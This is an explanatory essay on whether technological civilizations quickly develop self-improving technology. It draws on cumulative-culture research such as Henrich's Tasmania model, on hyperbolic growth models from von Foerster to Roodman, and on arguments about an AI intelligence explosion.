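# Do technological civilizations tend quickly toward self-improving technology?

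## What exactly is the claim?

Some writers on artificial intelligence and on extraterrestrial life hold that once a species builds up technology and passes it on outside its genes, by teaching, imitation or writing, it will probably go on to develop self-improving technology. This is technology whose products raise the rate at which technology itself improves. These writers also hold that the species will develop it soon, by the standards of evolution or astronomy.

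The claim applies only to species that already accumulate technology. It leaves open how often such species evolve, so it could hold whether a galaxy has one of them or millions. It is also about civilizations in general, but humanity is the only one anyone has been able to study.

Spelled out, the argument has six premises.

1. *Knowledge accumulates outside the genes.* Members of the species learn from each other well enough for skills to build up past what any individual could invent alone. Anthropologists call this cumulative culture. Archaeology bears on it, and so do experiments on how humans and other animals copy one another.
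2. *Accumulated tools help make further tools.* The evidence is the history of particular techniques, and of which ones made which others possible.
3. *The feedback accelerates.* Each round of improvement makes the next one come sooner or go further. Mathematical models of growth give the conditions under which this happens. Long-run data on population, output and research effort help to settle whether those conditions held.
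4. *The feedback takes over the work of invention itself.* Something the civilization has built comes to do what its inventors used to do. Direct evidence can come only from current AI research.
5. *Few civilizations leave the path.* Human history has stalls, collapses and bans to examine. Searches for civilizations around other stars bear on this too, though more loosely.
6. *All this is quick.* Here what counts is dates: of fossils, artefacts, factories and computers.

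Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises as descriptions of humanity. The disagreement is about the other four, and all six are less likely to hold together than it may seem. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 53%, and at 80% each the figure falls to 26%. But part of the claim can survive if a later premise fails. If the last premise fails, the tendency is still there but slow. If the fifth fails, the tendency is weak and many civilizations escape it. Whether the tendency exists, how strong it is and how fast it works are separate questions, and evidence on one often has no bearing on the others.

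If a defender of the argument can answer every example of a stalled society by denying that it was ever really accumulating technology, no example could count against the argument. To prevent this, the test for "accumulating" has to be something an observer could check before knowing whether the society later stalled, such as a toolkit that keeps growing over several generations.

### Broad and narrow self-improvement

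In the broad sense, self-improving technology includes ordinary tools that make better tools. Around 1800 the English toolmaker Henry Maudslay built lathes for cutting screws. The accuracy of such a lathe depended on its master screw, so a good lathe could cut a better screw, which could go into a better lathe. At every stage, people noticed the errors, thought of the corrections and decided what to build next.

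In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), an exchange between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson considered an extreme case of the broad sense. He imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve one another until it outgrows the rest of the economy. Loops of mutually improving tools are common and contribute to growth, but no company has taken over the world with one. Hanson's explanation was roughly that the tools needed to improve any given tool are scattered across the whole economy, so gains spread beyond any one company and everyone grows together.

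In the narrow sense, self-improving technology means AI recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research that yields better AI, which then does the next round of research. According to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the systems would have to handle the entire development cycle, from choosing research questions and designing experiments to building, testing and refining the next system.

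The classic statement of the narrow idea is by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, he argued, this machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

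Yudkowsky notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned Good's "unquestionably". Their doubt is justified, because Good's definition implies that the machine could design a better one but not that the improvements would stay large. If each generation of machines gained half as much as the one before, the machines would keep improving forever, but the total gain would never exceed twice the first gain. Good's argument needs a further premise about how hard each successive improvement is.

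With both senses in circulation, an argument can slip from one to the other without anybody noticing:

> Every technological society uses tools to make better tools, so technological societies tend toward self-improving technology. Self-improving technology produces an intelligence explosion, so technological societies tend toward an intelligence explosion.

Getting from the opening sentence, which is about lathes, to the third, which is about AI, requires two more claims: that machines can do the human part of the loop, and that the gains don't fade once they do. Critics can also overlook these extra claims when they treat doubts about an AI explosion as doubts about whether technology helps produce better technology at all.

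It is debatable how far apart the two senses are. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from the book *Reflections on Intelligence*, Vinding questions whether machines designing machines would be a radical shift. Machines already do much of the work of making machines, and handing over the rest might be more of the same. The best reply is that the remaining human work can be a bottleneck. Suppose people's work takes a tenth of the time in each round of improvement and machines do the rest. However fast the machines become, the round can't go more than ten times faster, because the human part still takes as long as before. Automating that part too removes the limit, so gradual automation can cause a sudden increase in speed. Whether research has a human part that is hard to automate is an empirical question.

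### Attractors and basins

People who believe in the tendency often describe it using the term "attractor", from the mathematics of changing systems. An attractor is a state or path toward which a system moves from many different starting points, and the set of those starting points is its basin. A marble released anywhere inside a smooth bowl rolls back and forth, loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom. The bottom is the attractor and the inside of the bowl is the basin. The marble returns to the bottom after a small push, but not after one that sends it over the rim.

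The claim raises several separate questions. The first is whether technological civilizations tend toward self-improving technology at all. If they do, we can ask how wide a range of starting conditions leads there, how large a disturbance it would take to divert a civilization, and how long the process takes. A slow process could lead to the same outcome as a fast one, only much later. There may also be other stable states. A civilization that has stayed the same for ten thousand years might be moving slowly toward self-improving technology, or it might have settled into one of those other states. Its members might be unable to tell which for a very long time.

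Udell (2022) applied the term to science in "The STEM Attractor" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), a short post in *Insights from Dath Ilan*, a series of forum posts prompted by a long work of web fiction. The post drew almost no votes, but it states the general claim more directly than the famous texts do. Udell argues that anything that can do some science and technology gains theories and tools that let it do more science and better technology, so civilizations that pick up any piece of science are prone to pick up more. Udell adds that the pull gets stronger as a civilization nears "scientific maturity", the point at which it knows all the science relevant to controlling its world.

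Udell thinks a civilization tends to keep learning unless it stalls under a totalitarian world government that it can't escape or destroys itself completely. He expects civilizations to converge only in science, so distant aliens would share humanity's physics but none of its ethics. Udell also argues explicitly from the broad sense of the claim to the narrow one. Natural selection made humans just smart enough to dominate their planet, then gradually stopped making them smarter as they took control of their surroundings. Science eventually lets such a species train new minds itself, which evolution no longer does for it.

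This argument rests on a mechanism, not on measured rates or a count of cases. The concept of an attractor doesn't include the idea that the pull strengthens along the way. In a round bowl, for example, the sideways pull on a marble weakens as it nears the bottom, where the slope flattens. A civilization might likewise find the last discoveries the hardest. So acceleration needs separate evidence, even if self-improving technology is an attractor.

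Udell treats the two exceptions, world government and self-destruction, as outside interruptions. But a world government gets its means of surveillance from science, and a species that destroys itself probably uses weapons that came from science. If so, the risk of either exception grows as a civilization advances. The tendency could therefore be real at every stage even if few civilizations reach self-improving technology.

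### How strong, and convergent on what?

Claims about the tendency come in at least four strengths, and they need very different support.

- **Possible.** Some civilization could reach self-improving technology. A single case would prove it, and in the broad sense humanity is that case.
- **Likely given no catastrophe.** Most civilizations that avoid disaster get there. This is Udell's version.
- **Likely overall.** Most civilizations get there, disasters included.
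- **Inevitable.** Every civilization that starts down the path gets there, whatever it does.

The gap between the middle two can be large. If only three in ten civilizations avoid catastrophe, and nine in ten of those reach self-improving technology, then 27% of all civilizations reach it and the claim is false in its overall form. The word "catastrophe" also needs a fixed meaning in advance. Udell's list has two items, tyranny and death. A civilization that stopped because it ran short of energy, or because it decided to stop and kept to that decision, would fit neither and would count against the claim. Expanding the list afterward to include it would weaken the claim.

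Hardly anyone defends inevitability without a condition. Good's "unquestionably" applies only once the first ultraintelligent machine exists. In the 1993 essay *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", where the singularity is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He thought governments could not hold it back because each advance brings too large a competitive advantage. That is close to inevitability, but it still depends on the singularity being possible. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) holds that AI systems are approaching a critical threshold but that crossing it is not inevitable. One can consistently believe that the tendency toward self-improvement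 is strong and that people can stop it.

The convergence claim is that most civilizations with accumulating technology reach self-improving technology, whatever their other differences. They need not take the same route or the same amount of time. One civilization might get there with electronic computers three centuries after its first factories, and another by breeding cleverer brains over thirty thousand years. Some writers defend the stronger claim that civilizations also converge on a route. The AI company Mechanize, for instance, argues in an essay that the order of human inventions was largely fixed in advance. The claim about outcomes could still be true if the claim about routes were false.

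Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon drew on this difference in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They call an intelligence explosion a convergent outcome, one that can come about by any of several paths and gathers momentum once it has started, like the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets. They add that people tend to underestimate the probability of outcomes with many paths, a bias that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. For example, if five independent paths each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67%.

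The routes may not be independent. Faster computers, better algorithms and brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain in software) could all fail for the same reason, for instance if research gets harder faster than researchers get better. If one shared obstacle decides everything, five routes are no more likely to succeed than one, and the chance stays at 20%. Muehlhauser and Salamon were also writing about what would follow human-level AI on Earth. Extending their point to all civilizations requires the earlier premises as well, all of which must hold.

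### Short compared with what?

"Quickly" only has meaning relative to a timescale. Four timescales are relevant, and compressing the whole history of life into a single year makes the differences between them easier to grasp.

| Clock | Rough length | If life's history took one year |
|---|---|---|
| Life on Earth | 4 billion years | 1 year |
| Human culture, counted from the first *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years | 39 minutes |
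| Industrialization | 250 years | 2 seconds |
| Electronic computing | 80 years | 0.6 seconds |

On the first clock, the claim about speed is easy to satisfy. If AI recursive self-improvement took another ten thousand years to arrive, it would come just over a minute later in the shrunken year, and an astronomer would still call that soon. On the second clock, progress looks much slower. More than 99.9% of the time since the first *Homo sapiens* had passed before the first factories, and most people who lived during that time would have noticed no technical progress in their lifetimes. An accelerating process would produce a long flat start like this, but so would a long wait for a lucky accident.

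So support for "soon" on one timescale doesn't carry over to a shorter one, and the comparison with evolution gives no grounds for expecting anything within decades. That would require knowing the feedback's generation time, which is how long a single round takes. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies this as a neglected parameter with a pivotal role. A round that includes training a human scientist takes decades, while one that consists of training a new AI model might take months.

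### What would count for or against it

It is worth fixing the tests before looking at the results, since almost any history can be told afterwards as progress with interruptions.

Three findings would support the claim. The first is that human societies with no contact between them developed the same techniques in roughly the same order. The second is that technology improved faster as more of it accumulated, over long periods and in more than one region. The third is that each generation of AI systems reduces the work needed to produce the next, and that this continues as people do less of the work.

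Other findings would undermine it. One is a large, secure and literate society that nobody had conquered or tyrannized, and that kept its knowledge for many centuries but added little to it. Another is a consistent pattern of research effort multiplying while progress stays level or slows, which would suggest that the feedback weakens over time. The fourth premise would be in doubt if AI systems took over most research tasks and progress did not speed up. The most damaging discovery would be a technosignature, an observable trace of technology on or around another world, from a civilization that was millions of years old and had apparently changed little in that time.

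The absence of signals from other civilizations is harder to interpret. The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that artificial minds replace a civilization soon after it sends its first radio signals, in which case listeners might hear very little even if the claim is right. They would also hear nothing if technological species were extremely rare or tended to destroy themselves. Observer selection also limits what we can infer from the human record, because only histories that produced observers can be observed from within. People who ask why technology took off are bound to live in a civilization where it did, however rare such civilizations are.

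## How does knowledge passed on outside the genes build on itself?

A child born among people who fish with nets learns from them how to make a net, so she doesn't have to invent it. If she finds a better knot, others copy it, and their children start from the improved version. Over many generations such improvements add up to cumulative culture, the first premise of the argument.

For knowledge to keep building on itself, learners have to copy well enough that most of what their teachers knew survives. Now and then somebody has to improve on it, and others have to notice the improvement and keep it. People can also combine techniques that have separate histories. A stone-tipped spear joins a worked stone to a wooden shaft, and according to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, making the joint takes a skill with adhesives that is very hard to pick up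 just by watching. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues called the whole process the ratchet effect, after the mechanism that turns forward but can't slip back.

Techniques can improve over generations even if nobody understands why the improvements work. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the mathematical study of cultural evolution, argued in 1985 that learners' errors and experiments can add up to steady improvement if people prefer to copy whoever is most skilled. For example, someone might tie a net slightly wrong and catch more fish, and others might copy the mistake until it becomes the standard method. Laboratory studies covered in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024) support this. Selectively copying successful solutions was enough to produce improvement, even when participants misunderstood why the solutions worked. Better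 copying still helps. In an experiment described in *The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution* (2025), people passed simple flint-working from one person to the next, and the skill survived better with teaching, especially spoken teaching, than when each person had to work backwards from the finished tool.

### Faster than genes, in principle

Genes accumulate improvements too, but they pass only from parent to child. By a standard formula of population genetics, a gene variant with a 1% advantage takes about 2,000 generations, or roughly 50,000 years in humans, to spread through a population of 10,000. A useful technique can spread through the same population within one lifetime, because adults can learn it from people who aren't their parents.

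Genes also can't normally cross from one species to another. In a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains* (2008), Hanson pointed out that chimpanzees had no way to acquire the genetic changes that gave early humans better brains, whereas human inventions spread between cultures by imitation. The dialogue is more about how ideas improve than how they spread. In it, two observers who have never met an intelligent being argue over what the first humans will do. The sceptic supposes brains might design things 50% faster than natural selection does. The believer says a thousand times faster, because selection has to test each design by letting it live or die, while a brain can examine a few designs and infer something about many others.

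Yudkowsky wrote this with hindsight, and the thousandfold figure is a character's guess. The figure also applies to brains that are already building on each other's work. Human ancestors barely improved their tools for most of the time they had them, so the speed of copying can't be the whole explanation.

### How many people does it take to keep a skill?

One possible limit is the number of people available to learn from. Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) contains the best-known model of it. In each generation everyone tries to copy the most skilled person, and most copies turn out worse than the original. The average change in skill per generation is

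**−α + β(0.577 + ln N)**

- **N** is the number of people who learn from one another. It can be larger than a village if villages mix, or much smaller than the census population.
- **α** (alpha) is how far a typical copy falls short of the original. Skills that are hard to learn have a high α.
- **β** (beta) is how much copies vary. With a high β, people make very different attempts, and a few of them surpass the expert.
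- **0.577** is Euler's constant, which comes from the bell-like but lopsided curve that Henrich used for the copying errors. **ln** is the natural logarithm.

In the equation, the most skilled person in a group of N is ahead of the average by β × ln N. People who copy her fall short of her skill by α, less a small correction of 0.577β for copies that happen to turn out well. The skill improves from generation to generation if her lead is larger than this loss, and decays if it is smaller, even though everyone is copying the best person.

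Setting the change to zero gives the break-even population, which depends only on the ratio of α to β. A skill with a ratio of 5 needs about 83 learners, and one with a ratio of 8 needs about 1,670. Henrich illustrates the effect with a group that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 1,000.

| Ratio α/β | Break-even population | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | With 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
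| 5 (easier skill) | 83 | +3.9β | +2.5β |
| 8 (harder skill) | 1,670 | +0.9β | −0.5β |

The same loss of people slows improvement in the easier skill but causes the harder one to decline. Each one-point increase in the ratio multiplies the number of learners needed by 2.7, while doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β to the rate of change. If tools become harder to learn as they become more elaborate, a population that keeps improving them will keep raising the number of learners it needs. To continue, it would need more people, more contact between groups, or better teaching, which lowers α.

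### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, sewn bark canoes and several kinds of net. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then vanished, although stone tools got somewhat better over the same period.

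Henrich's explanation doesn't depend on differences in intelligence, since he assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities. He estimated that there were 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact and that the pool of learners for a typical skill was about 800. By his equation, a pool of that size can maintain skills with a ratio up to about 7.3 and will gradually lose anything harder. He also compared the Tasmanians with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similarly cold maritime climate but kept in touch with the mainland. They had bows, harpoons, fishing nets and sewn clothing, so it is hard to argue that the climate made such things useless.

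Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject nearly all of this. They say that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. They say the Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which were all harder to make, though Henrich calls the canoes crude rafts. If the Tasmanians did drop an easy skill and keep difficult ones, that is the opposite of what the model predicts.

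Their other main objection is to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In many small societies children learn mostly from their parents, and if they learn only from their parents, the effect of population size disappears. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people typically learn from their parents first and then update if they see someone doing better. Henrich had already shown in his original paper that if people copy the best person only a fraction of the time, the change in skill is multiplied by that fraction but the break-even population stays the same. But this result requires children to copy their parents with no average loss, which is optimistic for skills that are supposed to be hard to copy.

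The reply leaves the details of the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and says that the theory depends little on this one example. That is probably right, but it also means the example is only weak evidence for the theory. There are other reports of lost skills. In the Torres Islands of Vanuatu, people who must have arrived in seaworthy canoes had only flimsy bamboo rafts by the early twentieth century. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands lost the canoe and had partly recovered it by the mid-nineteenth century. Henrich mentions both cases and admits that the evidence is too limited to favour any particular model.

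Broader comparisons haven't settled whether population size affects tool complexity. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortage. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and six found no such relation. Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies used census figures, but the model concerns the number of people who share information. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because hardly anyone has recorded how much past groups learned from each other.

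### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters can control who learns from whom. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, describes a 2013 experiment in which Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew one in a computer game that scored how much food it would catch. After each of fifteen rounds, the students saw their teammates' designs and scores. Most students began with worse tools than the one in the video, but those in groups of 8 and 16 ended with tools that were as good or better. Groups of 16 did about as well as groups of 8, so the benefit of a larger group seems to level off.

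The arrowhead was the simple task and the net was the complex one. *Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse for their size. *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014) responded by estimating that a person working alone would have an 80% chance of ending up on the simple task. At that rate, the chance that nobody in the group still makes nets is 64% for a pair and about 3% for a group of sixteen. The results were consistent with this, as individuals in larger groups were only slightly more likely to make nets and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Large groups keep a difficult skill alive because only one member has to retain it, and the experiment gives little reason to think that they make each member more capable.

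Having more people to learn from can also hinder improvement. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had 543 students build paper planes in chains of eight "generations". Each student first had to study the planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation, whether good or bad. With one plane to study, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres over the eight generations. With two it rose by 0.22 metres, and with four it fell by 0.23 metres. Students shown more planes copied less accurately, perhaps because they had too much to remember. In a separate condition, students who built eight planes on their own improved by 1.38 metres, so the task may be too easy to require learning from others.

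By contrast, *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (2022) describes an experiment by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues in which students learned tasks such as tying complicated knots. Chains in which students had five people to learn from did much better than chains in which they had one. The students could choose whom to watch, which probably explains most of the disagreement, since Henrich's model assumes that learners can find the expert and ignore everyone else.

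Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, cite five experiments that support a group-size effect, but say that too much contact can slow invention. When everyone sees everyone else's work, they settle on similar solutions and have fewer different ideas to combine. In models where ideas can be combined, progress is fastest at intermediate levels of contact, where groups stay different but sometimes meet. A civilization that joined all its members into one network might therefore be safe from losing knowledge but still invent less than it could.

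### A late start

Stone tools are the longest record of technology. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for when the tools became too complex for one person to have invented. They date this to about 600,000 years ago, in a summary quoted by Bownds (2024) in *Cumulative human culture began ~600,000 years ago, during the Middle Pleistocene*. Before then, the tools stayed simple for about 2.7 million years, more than four-fifths of the record.

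Other evidence roughly agrees. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) notes that regular use of fire, hearths and blades fixed to handles also appear in the Middle Pleistocene, and that accumulation may have begun before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* finds four levels of nested steps in how toolmakers struck flakes in the Oldowan, the earliest widespread style of stone tool, and six in the much later Acheulean, because the maker had to prepare the edge of the stone before striking it.

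The earliest toolmakers may have passed on very little. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022) argues that individuals could have worked out the basic techniques for themselves. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that people ever lost the knowledge. But the record would also be unbroken if each generation had reinvented the skill.

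The date of 600,000 years is less firm than it looks, because stone survives and almost nothing else does. Early humans could have accumulated knowledge about plants, hides, wood or tracking long before it showed in their stone tools. Even so, an observer who applied the test of a growing toolkit a million years ago would have had no grounds to say that these toolmakers were accumulating technology. They may have been in a different condition altogether, one in which a species makes tools for millions of years and improves them very little. (Whether other lineages could have left that condition is a separate matter.)

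### Do other animals accumulate culture?

Some animals have culture, though they were long thought to lack it. In 1953 a young Japanese macaque named Imo began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream to wash off the sand. Within a decade macaques were washing them in the sea between bites, perhaps for the flavour, and by the 1980s some were digging pools out of sight of thieves. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024) recounts this history and reports that bumblebees learned to open a two-step puzzle box from other bees, though bees left to themselves never managed it. That meets one common definition of cumulative culture, which is behaviour that no individual could invent alone. But humans worked out the solution and trained the first bees, so the experiment doesn't show whether a colony would ever produce such behaviour on its own.

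Groups of chimpanzees produce more for others to copy than lone chimpanzees do. In an experiment described in *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees*, chimpanzees could get food in 16 ways. Lone animals discovered an average of 1.5 of them in an hour, and groups discovered 4.3 times as many, partly because more animals were trying. Young children in a similar experiment went further and used early discoveries to reach harder levels. Every group of children reached the third level, while only a few children working alone reached even the second.

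The anthropologist Thomas Morgan and the biologist Marcus Feldman have proposed that human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, and that accumulation itself is more widespread. Other animals may improve a behaviour by a few steps and then stop, whereas humans keep finding new things to improve. *The transition from animal to human culture* argues that animal traditions generally don't improve at all, but it agrees that human culture is open-ended.

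If Morgan and Feldman are right, "accumulates technology" is too weak a condition for the claim about civilizations. A species could learn socially and build on what it had learned, but still run out of further steps within a few generations and so stop moving toward self-improving technology. The condition would have to be open-ended accumulation, and humans are the only living species known to meet it.

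### Bursts that run out

Accumulation can be open-ended without being self-reinforcing. A people might add songs to their repertoire forever without the old songs making new ones easier to write. Some tools, however, help to make others. In the essays that introduced UberTool, his imaginary self-improving company, Hanson said that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Some of these relations form loops, in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. When a loop is short and its links are strong, all the tools in it can improve together very quickly.

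Hanson observes that these bursts usually end soon. He counts at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He doesn't give a general reason why they end. One likely reason is that the easy improvements get used up, and the next ones depend on some tool outside the loop that hasn't improved.

Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals in San Francisco. The loop looked very promising, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. It had never become dramatically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights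 as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a big community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that the loop was too weak because the team's inventions did too little to increase its ability to produce more. A better mouse, for example, doesn't make its inventor smarter. Both explanations fit what happened, and one failed project isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

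The need for a large community suggests that population growth and technology could also reinforce each other. Better tools can feed more people, and more people can maintain and improve harder skills. Henrich's equation leaves this out because it treats N as given. Adam Powell and colleagues, who published a revised version of the model in 2009, suggested such a feedback but didn't explore it. It would also work in reverse. A group that lost a way of getting food might shrink, fall below the threshold for its next most difficult skill and lose that too. With only a few thousand people in contact with one another, a run of bad winters could undo an improvement that had taken generations, and hunter-gatherers may have spent much of prehistory moving back and forth across such thresholds. Whether growth must accelerate depends on how quickly the extra people find improvements and how much harder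 each improvement is than the last.

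## Must such a feedback loop accelerate?

A loop in which technology helps to improve technology can speed up, hold steady or fade. Economists who model such loops often start from one equation:

**rate of improvement = k × A^r**

A is the level of technology, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly the present level affects further progress. If r is 0, technology improves by the same amount at every step, whatever its level. If r is 1, doubling the level doubles the rate of improvement, which gives exponential growth, like compound interest. If r is 2, doubling the level quadruples the rate.

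Suppose r is 2, k is 0.001 and A starts at 10. Technology at first improves by 0.001 × 10² = 0.1 per step, or 1%, and takes 50 steps to reach 20. The next doubling takes 25 steps, the one after that 12.5, and so on. Since 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … adds up to 100, the formula reaches infinity at step 100, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. The table below varies r while keeping A's starting value at 10 and its growth in the first step at 1%.

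| r | First doubling | Second | Third | What the formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 steps | 200 | 400 | A straight line |
| 0.5 | 83 | 117 | 166 | Larger gains each step, but falling percentage growth |
| 1 | 69 | 69 | 69 | An exponential |
| 1.5 | 59 | 41 | 29 | Infinity at step 200 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | Infinity at step 100 |

Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so the doublings get shorter only if r is above 1. The row for 0.5 is a problem for the argument about civilizations. At that value, technology meets the broad definition of self-improving, because better technology raises the amount of improvement per step, but each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. A society could therefore have a working feedback loop for its whole history while its rate of progress, in percentage terms, kept falling.

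Hardly anyone who uses these formulas thinks a real quantity will become infinite. Forethought takes the date when the formula gives infinity as a sign that the model must stop describing the world sometime before then. The useful question is whether the formula describes a long stretch of history before it fails.

### The population that was due to become infinite

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied this kind of formula to the number of people in the world. They were at the University of Illinois, in the department of electrical engineering. Most animal populations grow more slowly as they get crowded, because the animals compete for food. The three authors suggested that humans might do the opposite, since people who communicate can cooperate against their environment, and more of them can cooperate better. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the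 time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve:

**population = 179 billion ÷ (years left)^0.99**

"Years left" is the time remaining until Friday, 13 November 2026, when the curve reaches infinity. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The curve was within about 7% of the estimates on average. The authors predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

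The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, according to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the disaster and thought some limit would prevent it. The 1960 paper proposes one, a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family to slightly more than two children.

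The formula did well for three decades. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when the actual population was 5.3 billion. But it gives about 27 billion for the start of 2020, when the actual population was about 7.8 billion. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) reports that there were about 8.3 billion people a month before the formula's date for an infinite population.

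Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave an economic explanation for why the curve fit for so long and then failed. Anyone can use an invention without using it up, so inventing something costs the same however many people benefit. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large improves its technology at twice the percentage rate. Before modern times, better technology mostly fed more people and did little to make each person richer. Together these assumptions imply that a population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which is the equation above with r equal to 2 and population in place of A.

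Kremer tested this using population estimates going back a million years, when perhaps 125,000 people were alive. The population grew by less than 0.001% a year until 10,000 BC, then by about 0.04% until the year 1, about 0.07% from then until 1600, and 2% in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year, and population size accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

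The same model explains why the acceleration ended. People can multiply only so fast, so once inventions come quickly enough, output grows faster than the population and incomes rise. Beyond some level of income, parents have fewer children. If the old relation had held, a world of 8 billion people would be growing by more than 4% a year, but it is growing by less than 1%. More people may still produce more inventions, and inventions still produce more food, but extra food no longer produces extra people, and losing one link is enough to stop such a loop from accelerating.

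Machines could replace the broken link, because an economy can use its output to build them however many children people have. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* notes that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can substitute very effectively for human labour.

### One smooth curve or a few jumps?

If a single feedback produced all the acceleration, any species with the same feedback should eventually get the same result. But the history can also be read as a series of separate jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes the world economy as three exponentials, labeled hunting, farming and industry. In Hanson's later, rounded figures, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Within each mode r is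 1, so the growth rate is constant. All the acceleration comes from the two jumps between modes, and each jump may have needed its own conditions. On this reading, a civilization could stay in the farming mode for an extremely long time.

The jumps don't necessarily support doubts that growth will speed up again. Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out that if the industrial economy was a new mode, a still faster one might follow. But the sequence offers no way to predict when, and two jumps are too few to establish a pattern.

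David Roodman defended a version of the smooth curve in 2020, in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. His model includes chance, so a plague or a lucky run of inventions changes the level from which later growth starts. In its central estimate, the curve reaches infinity around 2047, though Roodman didn't offer this as a forecast. He noted that earlier slowdowns had ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and that nobody can be sure whether the present slowdown will end the same way.

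In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, an essay from the same year, Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel objected that the early figures are too poor to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from a few separate jumps. Most of them are educated guesses, and the only well-measured acceleration is the one around the Industrial Revolution.

The data sets also depend on one another. De Long (1998) built the economic series that Hanson used, and took the early population figures from Kremer, who had taken most of them from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The main alternative, by the economic historian Angus Maddison, also draws heavily on that atlas for every date before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). So when these series agree about the distant past, their agreement may only reflect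 this shared source.

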